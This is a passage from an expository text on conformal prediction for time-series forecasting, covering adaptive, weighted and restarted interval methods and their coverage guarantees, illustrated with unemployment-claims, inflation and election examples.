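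### Tracking the width and predicting the errors

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) adjusts the half-width of the interval directly instead of the working miss rate. PID stands for proportional-integral-derivative control, which engineers use to keep a machine at a set speed or temperature. The proportional part adds η(missₜ − α) to the half-width after each outcome. If η is 1,000 claims and α is 0.1, a miss widens the interval by 900 claims on each side and a success narrows it by 100. The interval stays finite after any number of misses, but the long-run guarantee now requires the errors to have an upper limit, which can be unknown.

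A fixed η of 1,000 claims would have been far too small in March 2020, when errors reached millions. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent error. Suppose the agency had forecast that each week's claims would equal the latest published figure, with an interval of ±23,000. Under this rule, the first week's error of 3.0 million would have widened the interval to ±293,000, and the second week's error of 3.4 million would have widened it to about ±599,000. The interval would have missed in both of those weeks, when claims surged, but would have easily covered the third week's error of 42,000.

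The integral part responds to the total number of excess misses since the start. When this total gets too large, the integral part makes the interval wide enough to guarantee that it contains the next outcome. The derivative part is a second model that predicts the forecaster's errors, so that the interval can widen before a miss. This helps if the errors follow a pattern that the forecaster doesn't capture, such as a daily cycle. If there is no pattern, the second model adds noise and can make coverage less stable.

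In a test on electricity demand in New South Wales, both ACI and the full PID method covered about 90% of outcomes. With a neural network as the forecaster, their coverage was nearly identical (89.9% for ACI and 90.1% for PID), but at least a tenth of ACI's intervals were infinitely wide, and its median interval was more than twice as wide as PID's.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also applied the method to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead ensemble forecasts of deaths in California from late 2020 to late 2022. The intervals had nominal coverage of 80%. During the first winter wave, the ensemble's own intervals missed in eight of ten weeks, and the PID intervals missed in three.

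| California deaths, 80% intervals | Ensemble | With PID control |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in ten weeks of the winter wave | 8 | 3 |
| Coverage over the whole period | 82% | 86% |
| Longest run of misses | 6 | 2 |
| Average width, in deaths | 625 | 858 |

The ensemble's overall coverage was above 80%, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have approved the intervals that failed in the winter wave. Part of the improvement came from making the intervals 37% wider on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the better coverage in the wave to the second model, which learned from the ensemble's mistakes in all 50 states. Most states went through the wave at similar times, and few of the teams in the ensemble had accounted for the links between states. The gain therefore depended on information about this wave that was not available to a feedback rule based only on California's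 misses.

### Shrinking the steps

Constant steps keep moving the interval even when the data are stable, so the coverage of the next interval never settles and keeps returning to 0% and 100%. With γ = 0.005 this is mainly a theoretical concern, because αₜ would have to fall almost seven standard deviations below its average to reach zero. It matters more with larger steps. In another of the PID tests, on Amazon's share price, ACI with γ raised to 0.1 kept average coverage very close to 90%, but many of its intervals were infinitely wide.

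*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses steps that shrink over time, for instance in proportion to t^−0.6. On stable data, the probability that the next interval covers the outcome then converges to 90%. Long-run average coverage still converges to 90% on any data with bounded scores, but the bound on its distance from 90% shrinks like T^−0.4 instead of 1/T.

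The drawback is a slow response to late breaks. After 400 weeks, with a step that shrinks in this way, a miss widens the interval only about 1/36 as much as it did at the start. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a forecaster can return to a large step whenever she suspects a break and still keep the long-run guarantee, if such resets are rare enough. But she must first notice the break, which she can usually do only after several misses.

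### What an average can hide

A method can meet the long-run coverage target and still be useless. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a forecaster could issue an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. After T intervals, the share of misses would always be within 1/T of 10%, a much tighter bound than ACI's 181/T, even though this method uses no data or forecasts.

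To fix this, Bastani and colleagues require 90% coverage separately for each interval width a method uses. The trivial solution fails this check because its unlimited intervals have 100% coverage and its empty ones have 0%. Their method also maintains coverage within groups that the user defines in advance, such as states or age groups, even if they overlap.

These checks need a lot of data. A method that chooses among 40 widths over 120 months uses each width three times on average, which is far too few to estimate coverage. The extra requirement may also make a method slower to respond. In tests by Gibbs and Candès, the method of Bastani and colleagues adapted little to changes in share price volatility and often behaved almost exactly like the version with a fixed working rate.

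Given Bastani and colleagues' criticism, ACI might also reach its average by alternating between intervals that are too wide and too narrow. To check, Gibbs and Candès grouped the trading days by tuned ACI's working rate and calculated coverage within each group. If the method had only been compensating for past mistakes, its wide intervals would have contained the outcome too often and its narrow ones too rarely. Coverage was almost exactly 90% in most groups, so for daily share prices the method seems to have found roughly the right width most of the time.

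Even if all the intervals have a sensible width, the misses can be concentrated in a crisis. As with the agency whose benefit rules changed in its tenth year, an office's intervals can cover the outcomes in all 108 calm months of a decade, miss those in all 12 months of a crisis at the end, and still have coverage of exactly 90%. If the intervals have a constant width, they also pass Bastani and colleagues' check by width, since there is only one width. Checking coverage separately for crisis months would expose the failure, but the forecaster would need a way to recognise such months before their outcomes arrive.

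ACI can produce the same record, and the long calm period narrows its interval. With γ = 0.005, 108 successes in a row raise αₜ from 0.1 to 0.154. The agency would enter the crisis with an 84.6% interval, which for normally distributed errors is about 13% narrower than its original one. Twelve misses would then bring αₜ back to exactly 0.1, so by ACI's measure the agency would end the decade on target, with nothing left to correct.

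### When an average is enough

Average coverage suits people who make many similar decisions and care mainly about the total cost. For example, a retailer might order 5,000 products every week and lose about $100 whenever demand for a product falls outside its interval. With 90% coverage, she loses about $50,000 a week, regardless of which 500 products miss. A single office can pool its decisions over time in the same way. If each miss costs $10,000 in overtime, 12 misses over the decade cost $120,000, whether they come one at a time or all at once.

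This argument holds only if misses cost about the same and the office can carry money from good years to bad ones. Both conditions tend to fail in a crisis, when misses are larger and every office may need extra staff in the same month, so pooling across offices doesn't help either. An ordinary year may well satisfy the conditions for the retailer, but a pandemic that changes demand for everything at once would not.

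One response is to control the average loss instead of the number of misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the integral part of their method can do this. The forecaster gives each interval a loss anywhere from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 for a hit or 1 for a miss. An infinitely wide interval must have a loss of 0, and an empty one a loss of 1. The average loss then converges to the target on any data, by nearly the same proof.

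Suppose a benefits office defines its loss as the number of claims above the interval's upper limit, divided by 100,000 and capped at 1. Twelve misses of 5,000 claims each over 120 months give an average loss of 0.005. Twelve misses of 100,000 claims each give an average loss of 0.1, although coverage is 90% in both cases. If the office chose a target of 0.005, large misses would widen its intervals much more than small ones.

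The weakness is that the office must set the maximum loss in advance. On this scale, the error of 3 million claims in March 2020 would count the same as an error of 100,000. If the office had instead divided by 3 million, an ordinary miss of 5,000 would have a loss of less than 0.002, and the intervals would hardly respond to it. Like standard ACI, the loss-weighted version also widens the interval only after the first high-loss miss, when the office has already incurred the loss.

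### The cost of stricter control

Two papers from November 2026 quantify the drawbacks of stricter rules on the number of misses, which might seem to solve some of these problems. Both calculations assume stable data, where every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution.

Gui and colleagues study rules under which the permitted deviation of the share of misses shrinks like T^−β. ACI is not the best method under these rules. If its steps shrink as fast as the rule allows, its total error in next-interval coverage grows like T^((1+β)/2), which is worse than the best possible rate for every β between 0 and 1. At β = 1/2, the total error grows like T^0.75 for ACI and T^0.5 for the best method. Ignoring constant factors, ACI's total error after 10,000 periods would be ten times that of the best method.

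The method that achieves the best rate uses ordinary split conformal intervals unless the next outcome could break the rule. If one more miss would break it, the method issues an unlimited interval, and if one more success would break it, the method issues an empty one. The trivial solution uses the same two kinds of interval, but on stable data this method needs them only occasionally.

They could still be awkward for a real office. Suppose the rule allows the number of misses to differ from 0.1t by at most 0.5√t after t months. If the first 25 months pass without a miss, the office gets an empty interval in month 26, which is useless for staffing, because another month without a miss would put coverage too far above 90%.

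Liu studies a one-sided rule that avoids empty intervals of this kind. The number of misses must never exceed one tenth of the number of predictions so far, rounded down. Liu's example is a workshop that can make one emergency correction for every ten parts it inspects, and can save unused corrections but not borrow future ones. Under this rule, the first nine intervals must be unlimited. With monthly forecasts, the office would get no usable range until the tenth month.

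After that, the rule still requires some extra width, even if the forecaster knows the exact distribution of the errors. Intervals with exactly 90% coverage will sometimes exceed the quota through bad luck, so she has to widen them in advance to build up a reserve of unused misses. Liu measures the total extra width compared with ordinary 90% intervals and finds that the minimum depends on when someone evaluates it:

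- If she knows the evaluation date in advance and only the expected total on that date matters, it grows like log T.
- If the expected total must stay low at every date up to T, its largest value grows like T^(1/3).
- If someone picks out the worst moment of each run in hindsight, the expected total at that moment grows like √T.

All three grow more slowly than the number of predictions, so the extra width per prediction shrinks towards zero. In one of Liu's examples, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and an ordinary 90% interval has an average width of about 0.88. Over 16,380 predictions, the best possible method under the second criterion needs a total extra width of about 5.7, or 0.0003 per prediction. These calculations require a maximum width. Benefit claims have no obvious maximum, so the office would have to assume one.

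Liu also tested the quota on California house prices. ACI exceeded it in every run, by up to 12 misses. Liu then added a safeguard that issued the widest possible interval whenever another miss would have broken the quota. This removed all the violations and increased the average interval length by 2.9% with one forecaster and 4.1% with another.

The quota of one miss in ten still holds if the data change, as long as each outcome arrives before the next prediction, though the intervals may then have to be much wider. But misses can still cluster, because a calm period with few misses leaves room for more of them later. After 108 months without a miss, the office could miss in every one of the next 12 months and still have missed no more than one month in ten overall.

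## Weighting past data by relevance

ACI changes the working miss rate but gives all past errors equal weight. Weighted methods give more weight to errors from situations that resemble the present one. A forecaster who knows which situations those are can restore coverage before the first miss, whereas ACI can do so only after misses occur. She might judge resemblance by predictor values, date or the state of the economy.

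### Likelihood-ratio weights

Covariate shift is the easiest change to correct. In an earlier example, a 90% interval contained 95% of outcomes in one group and 70% in another, and overall coverage fell to 80% when the first group's share of cases fell from four fifths to two fifths. Call the groups A and B. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore coverage by weighting each past case by its likelihood ratio,

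w(x) = (probability of x among new cases) / (probability of x among past cases),

where x stands for the predictor values. Here the only predictor is the group, so an A case has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a B case has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3.

If X₁, …, Xₙ are the predictor values of the past cases and Xₙ₊₁ those of the coming case, case i has the normalised weight

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ₊₁)).

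The forecaster goes through the past errors from smallest to largest, adding up their normalised weights pᵢ, and stops when the total reaches 1 − α. The error at which she stops becomes the half-width of the interval. The coming case also has a weight, but nobody knows its error yet, so the method treats that error as infinite. When all the weights are equal, each pᵢ is 1/(n+1) and the result is the ordinary split conformal interval.

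Suppose the agency predicts individual benefits and has 100 past claimants, 80 from group A and 20 from group B. The A errors have a total weight of 40 and the B errors 60. The old interval contains 76 of the A errors and 14 of the B errors, which together weigh 38 + 42 = 80 out of 100, matching its 80% coverage on the new mix. The weighted interval has to be wider to reach 90%. It might contain 99% of outcomes in group A and 84% in group B, which gives 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 84% = 90%.

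Coverage in group B is still below 90%, because the guarantee applies only to the average over the new mix. The agency could instead calibrate each group separately, which requires no weights and would give 90% coverage in both groups whatever the mix. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, point out that this stronger guarantee is useful only if every group has a fairly large number of past cases.

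The proof changes only the third step of the rank argument. Suppose someone knows the n+1 cases but not which one came last. With exchangeable data, each case has probability 1/(n+1) of being last. Under covariate shift, a case is more likely to be last if its predictor values have become more common, and case i has probability pᵢ. In the example, each B claimant is six times as likely as each A claimant to be the new one. The errors up to the half-width have a total weight of at least 1 − α, so the new case's error is among them with at least that probability.

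Unequal weights make the calibration data less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which is the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative. For the 100 claimants it is 100² / (80 × 0.25 + 20 × 9) = 50. The interval's true coverage would therefore depend on luck in the calibration data about as much as if the agency had only 50 past claimants.

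Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created the shift by drawing the test cases with unequal probabilities, so they knew the correct weights. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, average coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with them. Coverage varied more between splits than without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size explained all the extra variation.

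A forecaster usually has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell new predictor values from old ones, which requires no new outcomes. If the classifier gives a case a 75% chance of being new, its weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3, up to a constant factor that cancels out in pᵢ. In the wing test, coverage with estimated weights was 91.0%. Conditions were favourable, with only five predictors and no change in the relation between predictors and noise.

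### Where likelihood-ratio weights fail

Errors in the weights reduce coverage. If the weights are scaled to average 1 over the past distribution, the loss is at most half their average absolute error, according to a bound by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès that Bhattacharyya and Barber cite. Suppose the agency thinks group B makes up 40% of new claimants when the true share is 60%. The bound then allows a loss of up to 20 percentage points, but the actual loss depends on how much the interval's coverage differs between the groups. An interval that contains 98% of outcomes in group A and 78% in group B would have 90% coverage on the assumed mix and 86% on the true one.

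A change in how the outcome depends on the predictors is more serious than a change in the mix of predictors, because weighting by the predictors doesn't correct it. When the mix of states among new unemployment claims changed in March 2020, the agency could have given Californian cases a weight of about 0.26 (6%/23%) and Pennsylvanian ones about 2.2 (13%/6%) as soon as the states reported their claims. But if the newly unemployed hotel and restaurant workers had smaller benefits than earlier claimants from the same state, these weights would have corrected the mix of states but not the distribution of errors within each state.

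In a more extreme case, the agency's forecasts have never been off by more than $100, and then the government adds $300 a week to every benefit. When the score is the absolute error, a weighted half-width is always one of the past errors or infinite. No weights can produce a finite half-width above $100, so every finite interval misses.

In theory, weights can also correct some changes of this kind. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a version for any shift with a known joint likelihood ratio over predictors and outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss the special case of label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes but the predictor values that go with each outcome stay the same. In an epidemic, more patients may have the disease while its symptoms remain unchanged. But the forecaster needs to know how much the frequency of each outcome has changed.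 An agency that knew this about benefits would already know about the $300 and could add it to its forecasts.

The method also needs past cases that resemble the new ones. If some predictor values never occurred before, the likelihood ratio divides by zero. Bhattacharyya and Barber treat a group without past cases as having infinite errors. If such a group makes up 5% of new cases, the interval must contain about 94.7% of outcomes in the other groups to reach 90% overall. If it makes up more than 10%, the interval is infinitely wide.

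Rare groups cause similar trouble. Suppose only one of the 100 past claimants belongs to a group that now makes up 30% of new ones. That claimant has a weight of 30, and the effective sample size falls to about 11. The next claimant from the same group has a normalised weight of 30/130, or 23%. Since this exceeds 10%, her interval is unlimited.

### Recency weights and the total variation bound

A forecaster of weekly claims or monthly inflation usually can't calculate a likelihood ratio, because she doesn't know how the process will change. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proposes weights that she fixes before seeing the data. A common choice is ρᵏ for the error from k periods ago, with ρ slightly below 1. The coming observation has a weight of 1. The forecaster then normalises the weights and reads off the half-width as before.

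If the data are in fact exchangeable, fixed weights of at most 1 keep the guarantee of at least 90% coverage. If not, Barber and colleagues prove that

coverage gap ≤ p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ,

where pᵢ is the normalised weight of the i-th past score. The term dᵢ is a total variation distance. It compares the joint distribution of all n+1 scores with their joint distribution after the i-th and the last score trade places. If the scores are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two scores, and never more than 1.

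The proof works by swapping two scores at random:

1. Draw a position K from 1 to n+1, choosing position i with probability pᵢ, and swap the K-th score with the last one.
2. Call a position strange if its score lies above the weighted 1 − α quantile of the whole list. In any list of numbers, the strange positions have a total weight of at most α.
3. If the interval misses, position K of the swapped list is strange. That position now holds the coming score. The interval's limit was at least as high as the quantile of the swapped list, because the method had assigned the coming observation's weight, the largest of all, to an infinite error.
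4. Swapping the i-th score with the last one raises the probability that position i is strange by at most dᵢ. Without the swap, the expected total weight of strange positions is at most α. The probability of a miss is therefore at most α + p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ.

If the scores are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every dᵢ is zero. The proof requires no assumption about the data, but the forecaster needs one to calculate the bound, because each dᵢ depends on the unknown distribution of the next score.

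The bound can be small even for data that are clearly not exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give an example with yes-or-no outcomes whose probability alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. If the two probabilities are 51% and 49%, a long enough record would almost certainly reveal the pattern, yet the coverage gap is at most 4 percentage points. The bound is small because it depends only on single swaps, each of which is hard to detect.

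For gradual drift, the bound on coverage loss is 2ε/(1 − ρ), where ε is the most the distribution can move in one period, measured by total variation distance. In an earlier example, outcomes drifted away from the forecasts by 0.05 standard deviations a month, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.02. Even with ρ = 0.9, the bound then allows coverage to fall by as much as 40 percentage points. The bound can justify giving recent data more weight, but it is often too loose to predict coverage.

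### Recency weights after a complete break

Suppose the agency has a very long record and the process then changes so much that the old and new errors have no values in common. Each dᵢ from before the break can then be as large as 1, while each dᵢ from after it is zero if the new errors are independent. The bound therefore equals the normalised weight on the old errors, which is ρᵏ⁺¹ when the agency has seen k outcomes since the break.

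| | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on old errors at the break | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Weight on old errors after 50 new outcomes | 60% | 7% | 0.5% |
| New outcomes needed to bring it down to 10% | 229 | 44 | 21 |
| Weight of the coming observation | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Effective sample size | 199 | 39 | 19 |

With ρ = 0.99, the old errors keep more than 10% of the weight for over four years of weekly data, or 19 years of monthly data. In the worst case, where all the new errors are larger than all the old ones, the interval misses the first ten outcomes. After 50 outcomes, 40% of the weight is on new data, which brings coverage to at least 75%, although the bound guarantees only 30%. With ρ = 0.95, the interval misses the first two outcomes, and coverage is at least 76% after ten.

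A smaller ρ discounts data from the old process faster but leaves less data for calibration. With ρ = 0.9 and a record of finite length, the coming observation has slightly more than 10% of the weight, and the method treats its error as infinite. The past errors together have less than 90% of the weight, so a 90% interval has to be unlimited. It would certainly contain the outcome after a break, but it would be uninformative in every week.

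A simple window can avoid this problem. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes weights of 1 for the latest observations and 0 for all earlier ones. A window of 19 errors has the same effective sample size as ρ = 0.9, but the coming observation has only 5% of the weight, so the half-width is the 18th smallest error. The old errors are gone after 19 weeks. The agency's coverage would still vary widely, as described at the start, because the window holds only 19 errors.

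The right ρ depends on how often the process changes, which the forecaster doesn't know. Barber and colleagues leave open how best to choose the weights.

### Tests of recency weights

In simulations, Barber and colleagues predicted an outcome from four predictors over 2,000 periods, with ρ = 0.99. The relation between predictors and outcome changed abruptly after 500 and 1,500 periods in one version and drifted steadily in another. They also used half-hourly data on electricity transfers between the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria over two and a half years. They compared equal weights with recency weights, and then also gave recent data more weight when fitting the forecaster.

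| Coverage (average width) | Equal weights | Weighted errors | Weighted errors and forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.0% (3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Two abrupt changes | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Steady drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity transfers | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |

Weighting the errors restored most of the lost coverage by widening the intervals. Also updating the forecaster made the intervals narrower than the unweighted ones in every case with a change, and almost a third narrower after abrupt changes. An agency whose forecaster can adapt would therefore gain more from improving its forecasts than from widening the intervals around outdated forecasts.

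On the electricity data, the unweighted intervals covered too few of the true values in the middle of the period, when transfers were harder to predict. To check that the order of the data was responsible, Barber and colleagues shuffled the observations and repeated the test. Coverage was then between 89.9% and 90.8% for all three methods.

Barber and colleagues ran their third test on the 2020 US presidential election. They calibrated on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote since 2016 in the other 1,957. Each calibration county's weight depended on how closely its 2016 population resembled that of the county they were predicting, rather than on recency. They chose the strength of the weighting so that the effective sample size was about 100.

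Weighting the errors raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0%, and also weighting the forecaster raised it to 84.0%. With a different forecasting method, weights raised coverage from 78.2% to about 83.5%. The weights removed roughly half of the coverage gap. The remaining gap suggests that counties with similar populations still voted differently in different parts of the country. These weighted intervals used no results from outside the Eastern time zone, so the task was considerably harder than ACI's in the election test by Gibbs and Candès.

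Stocker and colleagues compared weighting with other methods on simulated series. When nothing changed, static, weighted and adaptive intervals all covered close to 90% of outcomes. In another simulation, the average of the series rose by one standard deviation at the start of a test period of 300 outcomes, and the forecaster was not refitted. Static intervals covered about 84% of those outcomes, and intervals based on the 50 latest calibration errors covered about 81%.

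They report coverage of about 90% for recency weights with ρ = 0.99. This is hard to reconcile with the design they describe, in which every weighted error came from before the shift. Those errors all had the same distribution, so giving the later ones more weight should not have helped. They also report coverage near 90% for ACI with a step of only 0.001, although 50 extra misses would have lowered its working miss rate only from 10% to 5%. The result for a method called EnbPI is easier to explain, because it keeps replacing its oldest errors with new ones, so its calibration data soon included errors from after the shift.

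The simulation is therefore weak evidence that recency weights can handle a sudden shift. The tests by Barber and colleagues, which added new errors to the calibration data as they arrived, are better evidence, at least for average coverage.

### Regime-similarity weights

Recent data aren't always the most relevant. Stocker and colleagues note that a heatwave may resemble one from two years ago more than it resembles the weather of two days ago. They describe methods that use a neural network to search the record for similar situations and weight those more heavily. An economic forecaster could similarly weight errors from earlier recessions more heavily when the economy enters a new one.

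*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) weights past months by their similarity to the present one. A statistical model divides past months into a few regimes according to their predictor values and gives each month a probability of belonging to each regime. To compare two months, the method multiplies their probabilities for each regime and adds up the products. Suppose there are two regimes and the present month has an 80% chance of belonging to the first. A past month with a 90% chance of belonging to that regime gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while one with a 10% chance gets 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

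This can bring back useful errors from long ago, but only if the present regime has occurred before and can be identified from the predictors. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the model assigns even an unprecedented month to its existing regimes. Oancea shows that when regimes overlap and the predictors can't separate them clearly, coverage within a regime may be too low even if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

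The full method multiplies the regime weight by a recency weight, an estimated likelihood ratio between recent and older predictor values, and a weight for closeness to the present predictor values. It also divides each error by its predicted size and adjusts the working miss rate as ACI does. Oancea proves a bound on the coverage error that adds up the estimation errors of these parts. The bound also includes a term for the change in the distribution of errors for given predictor values, which remains however well the forecaster estimates the weights. A fixed recency weight also limits the effective sample size to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so a longer record doesn't bring the bound to zero.

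### Results on 48 economic series

Oancea compared this method with six others on 48 series, forecasting one step ahead. The series were inflation in each of the 27 EU countries and the euro area, 13 US economic and energy series, and seven daily financial series. All methods used the same forecaster, which was fitted only once. The rolling method recalibrates on the latest errors, weighting them equally.

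| Nominal coverage 90% | Mean coverage | Lowest coverage on any series | Series below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime-weighted method | 89.0% | 80.7% | 0 |
| Tuned ACI | 88.3% | 80.8% | 0 |
| ACI | 88.4% | 79.5% | 1 |
| Strongly adaptive method | 86.8% | 75.0% | 5 |
| Rolling | 84.1% | 65.5% | 16 |
| PID control | 82.5% | 65.5% | 20 |
| Static | 78.1% | 52.4% | 22 |

The static intervals failed badly on many series, and the regime-weighted method came closest to 90% coverage on average. But plain ACI achieved almost all of the improvement, and the difference in calibration between the regime-weighted method and tuned ACI was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). The 28 inflation series went through the same surge under similar monetary conditions, so the table contains much less evidence than 48 independent series would.

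Oancea then removed one component at a time. Without the ACI-style adjustment of the working miss rate, the average distance between a series' coverage and 90% rose from 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points. Without the recency weight, it rose to 3.6. Without the regime weight, it stayed at 2.6. The method's good coverage therefore seems to come mainly from the ACI-style adjustment and partly from the recency weight, with almost no contribution from the regime weight.

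The regime-weighted method's intervals were also among the widest. The strongly adaptive method's intervals were about a fifth narrower, but they covered less than 85% of outcomes on 20 series, compared with 10 for the regime-weighted method. On a standard score that adds a penalty for misses to the width, the regime-weighted method ranked third, behind the strongly adaptive method and tuned ACI. Oancea recommends the regime-weighted method for institutions that must meet a stated coverage rate and can accept wider intervals.

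The regime-weighted method did worse on simulated data. In seven scenarios with different kinds of change, its coverage was always between 90% and 91.2%, but it never had the best combined score, and its average rank was 6.57 out of seven. After an abrupt change, static intervals covered only 52.3% of outcomes. Plain ACI covered 90.0% and the regime-weighted method 90.4%, but ACI had the better combined score. Tuned ACI also scored better when several kinds of change occurred together, the situation the regime-weighted method was designed for. Oancea suggests that the simulated changes were regular enough for simple feedback to follow, and accepts that these results don't support combining the weights.

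The regime-weighted method's advantage in coverage was larger at longer horizons, but all the leading methods performed worse there. At twelve steps ahead, coverage was 84.2% for the regime-weighted method, 82.2% for tuned ACI and 78.6% for the strongly adaptive method. Feedback on a twelve-month forecast arrives a year later, and the weights reflect conditions when the forecast is made rather than when the outcome occurs. On one series, up to 17% of the regime-weighted intervals were unbounded.

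The inflation surge of 2021–23 was the most relevant episode for the method's purpose. Oancea reports that the method had the highest coverage of all those compared during the surge. In charts for Germany and Romania, its intervals widen earlier than those of tuned ACI and narrow again afterwards. However, the discussion of these charts does not include a coverage rate for the surge months alone. The data were also final, revised figures, which a forecaster would not have had at the time.

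Average coverage over the whole test period can't show how well the intervals perform early in a surge, since missing in each of the first six months would lower coverage over ten years of monthly forecasts by only 4.5 points. The weights also depend on past values of the series, which look normal until the surge has begun. In its first month, the method would still select errors from calm months, so the interval would be about as wide as in a calm month.

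## Coverage at an unforeseen break and how fast it returns

Static intervals, ACI and recency weights all lose coverage in the first month of a surge, as the regime-weighted method does. Fang proves that no method can avoid this loss unless the forecaster issues intervals of unlimited width or assumes something about the break. The forecaster has more influence over how long the loss lasts.

### The impossibility argument

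The argument has four premises:

1. The forecaster issues the interval before she sees the outcome.
2. The data she has at that moment, including any predictors for the coming month, have the same probability distribution whether or not the process is about to change.
3. The interval is always finite.
4. The break can move the outcome by any amount.

A large enough unforeseen break can bring the next interval's coverage as close to zero as one likes. Because the interval is always finite, it lies between −K and K with a probability of at least 99% for some large enough number K. Suppose the process changes so that the next outcome follows a bell curve centred far above K, with at most a 1% chance of falling below K. The forecaster's data don't reveal the change, so her interval still lies between −K and K with a probability of at least 99%. When it does, it has at most a 1% chance of containing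 the outcome. The same argument works for any probability smaller than 1%, with a larger K and a more distant outcome.

In this proof, the break depends on the method, so every method fails at some break, but no single break has to make them all fail. The agency's range of 203,000 to 249,000 claims fails if claims jump to 3 million. A range that reached 5 million would still hold after that jump, but not after a jump to 50 million.

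A forecaster could hedge by randomly making some of her intervals unlimited. If a break is large enough, only an unlimited interval will contain the outcome. To have 90% coverage at any possible break, she would therefore need to issue an unlimited interval nine times out of ten.

She could get around the timing by waiting for partial data, such as early counts from a few states. These would reveal a break that had already begun, but an office that schedules staff a week ahead can't wait for them.

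To foresee a break, a forecaster needs a warning sign. Hospitals have one for epidemic deaths, because infections rise first. In March 2020, orders to close businesses were a warning that unemployment claims would rise. But she also has to know how far the outcome moves after such a sign. No earlier record contained closures on that scale, so she had reason to widen the interval but no way to know by how much.

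When an outcome has natural limits, an interval must span the whole possible range to be sure of covering the outcome after an unrestricted break. For a vote share, that interval is 0% to 100%, which is as uninformative as an unlimited one. Any narrower interval leaves out some values, and the break could put the vote share at one of them.

The remaining option is to restrict the break, for instance by assuming a maximum size. Only this option gives a useful interval when there is no warning of the break, but it depends on an assumption that may fail.

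### Controlling averages instead

One failure has little effect on a long average, so Fang controls averages of the true miss rate instead. With a probability of at least, say, 95%, the average since the start of monitoring never exceeds the target, whatever breaks occur. ACI doesn't guarantee this, because it limits observed misses, which may be low through luck, and allows some extra misses while it adjusts to a change. Fang's method runs ACI on a count of misses inflated by a margin for luck and a reserve for the adjustment. When the count leaves no room for another miss, the interval covers every possible value.

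Any method with this guarantee has a similar drawback. A break could come at any time, so the forecaster can issue a finite interval only if the average miss rate would stay within the target even if that interval missed. With a target of 10%, a miss before the tenth period would push the average above the target, so the first nine intervals must almost always be unlimited. Fang's own method takes longer to produce a finite interval. For a 10% target and 95% confidence, the formulas imply that the first one comes after about three and a half years of monthly data with one version of the margin, and after almost 13 years with the version that gave the narrowest intervals in Fang's tests.

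Fang simulated 500 histories of 10,000 periods, each with two breaks and a target miss rate of 5%. With the new method, the true average miss rate stayed below the target throughout every history, whereas with ACI it exceeded the target at some point in almost all of them. In the first 4,000 periods, 16% of the new method's intervals were unlimited and the finite ones were about 7% wider than ACI's, which is a modest drawback for someone with thousands of observations.

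A guarantee on average coverage since the start of monitoring can hold even if coverage over the past year was poor, so Fang also controls averages over recent windows. This works much less well. When the window covered the latest half of the record, 46% of intervals in the first 4,000 periods were unbounded. With a fixed window of 500 periods, 96% were unbounded over the whole record.

A 12-month window with a 10% target miss rate shows why, since it allows only 1.2 expected misses. A break could make any finite interval certain to miss, so the forecaster must reserve one miss for that interval, which leaves a total miss probability of 0.2 for the other 11. She could issue finite intervals all year if each of these had a miss probability below 2%, but she can't observe the probabilities. After a break caused one near-certain miss, she would have to issue unlimited intervals for the next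 11 months in case there was another.

Fang's method estimates the misses in a window by subtracting one running total from another, and the uncertainty in both totals grows roughly with the square root of the time since monitoring began. That uncertainty eventually becomes too large relative to a window of fixed length. Fang therefore recommends windows that grow faster than the square root of elapsed time, or a limited monitoring period.

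### Restarting on a known date

After the first miss, the forecaster can start to learn the new process. The simplest case is a break whose date everyone knows in advance, such as a change in market rules. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, uses two measures to study how quickly coverage returns after such a break. The *reliability gap* is the expected distance between next-interval coverage and the nominal 90%. The *frequency gap* is the distance between the share of misses in a finished period and the target of 10%. Intervals that are too wide count against a method as much as those that are too narrow.

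Li studies two ways to restart after a break. *Restarted calibration* discards all errors from before the break and sets the interval width from the n errors since. *Restarted ACI* keeps ACI's running adjustment but moves the width to the 90th percentile of all errors so far, then takes larger steps for a while.

If the errors are independent, the reliability gap of restarted calibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of errors used to set the interval's width. The gap arises because the share of the true distribution below a sample's 90% point typically differs from 90% by about 0.24/√n. Quadrupling the number of errors therefore halves the gap. If the errors are dependent but the dependence fades quickly, the bound on the gap is larger by a factor of log n.
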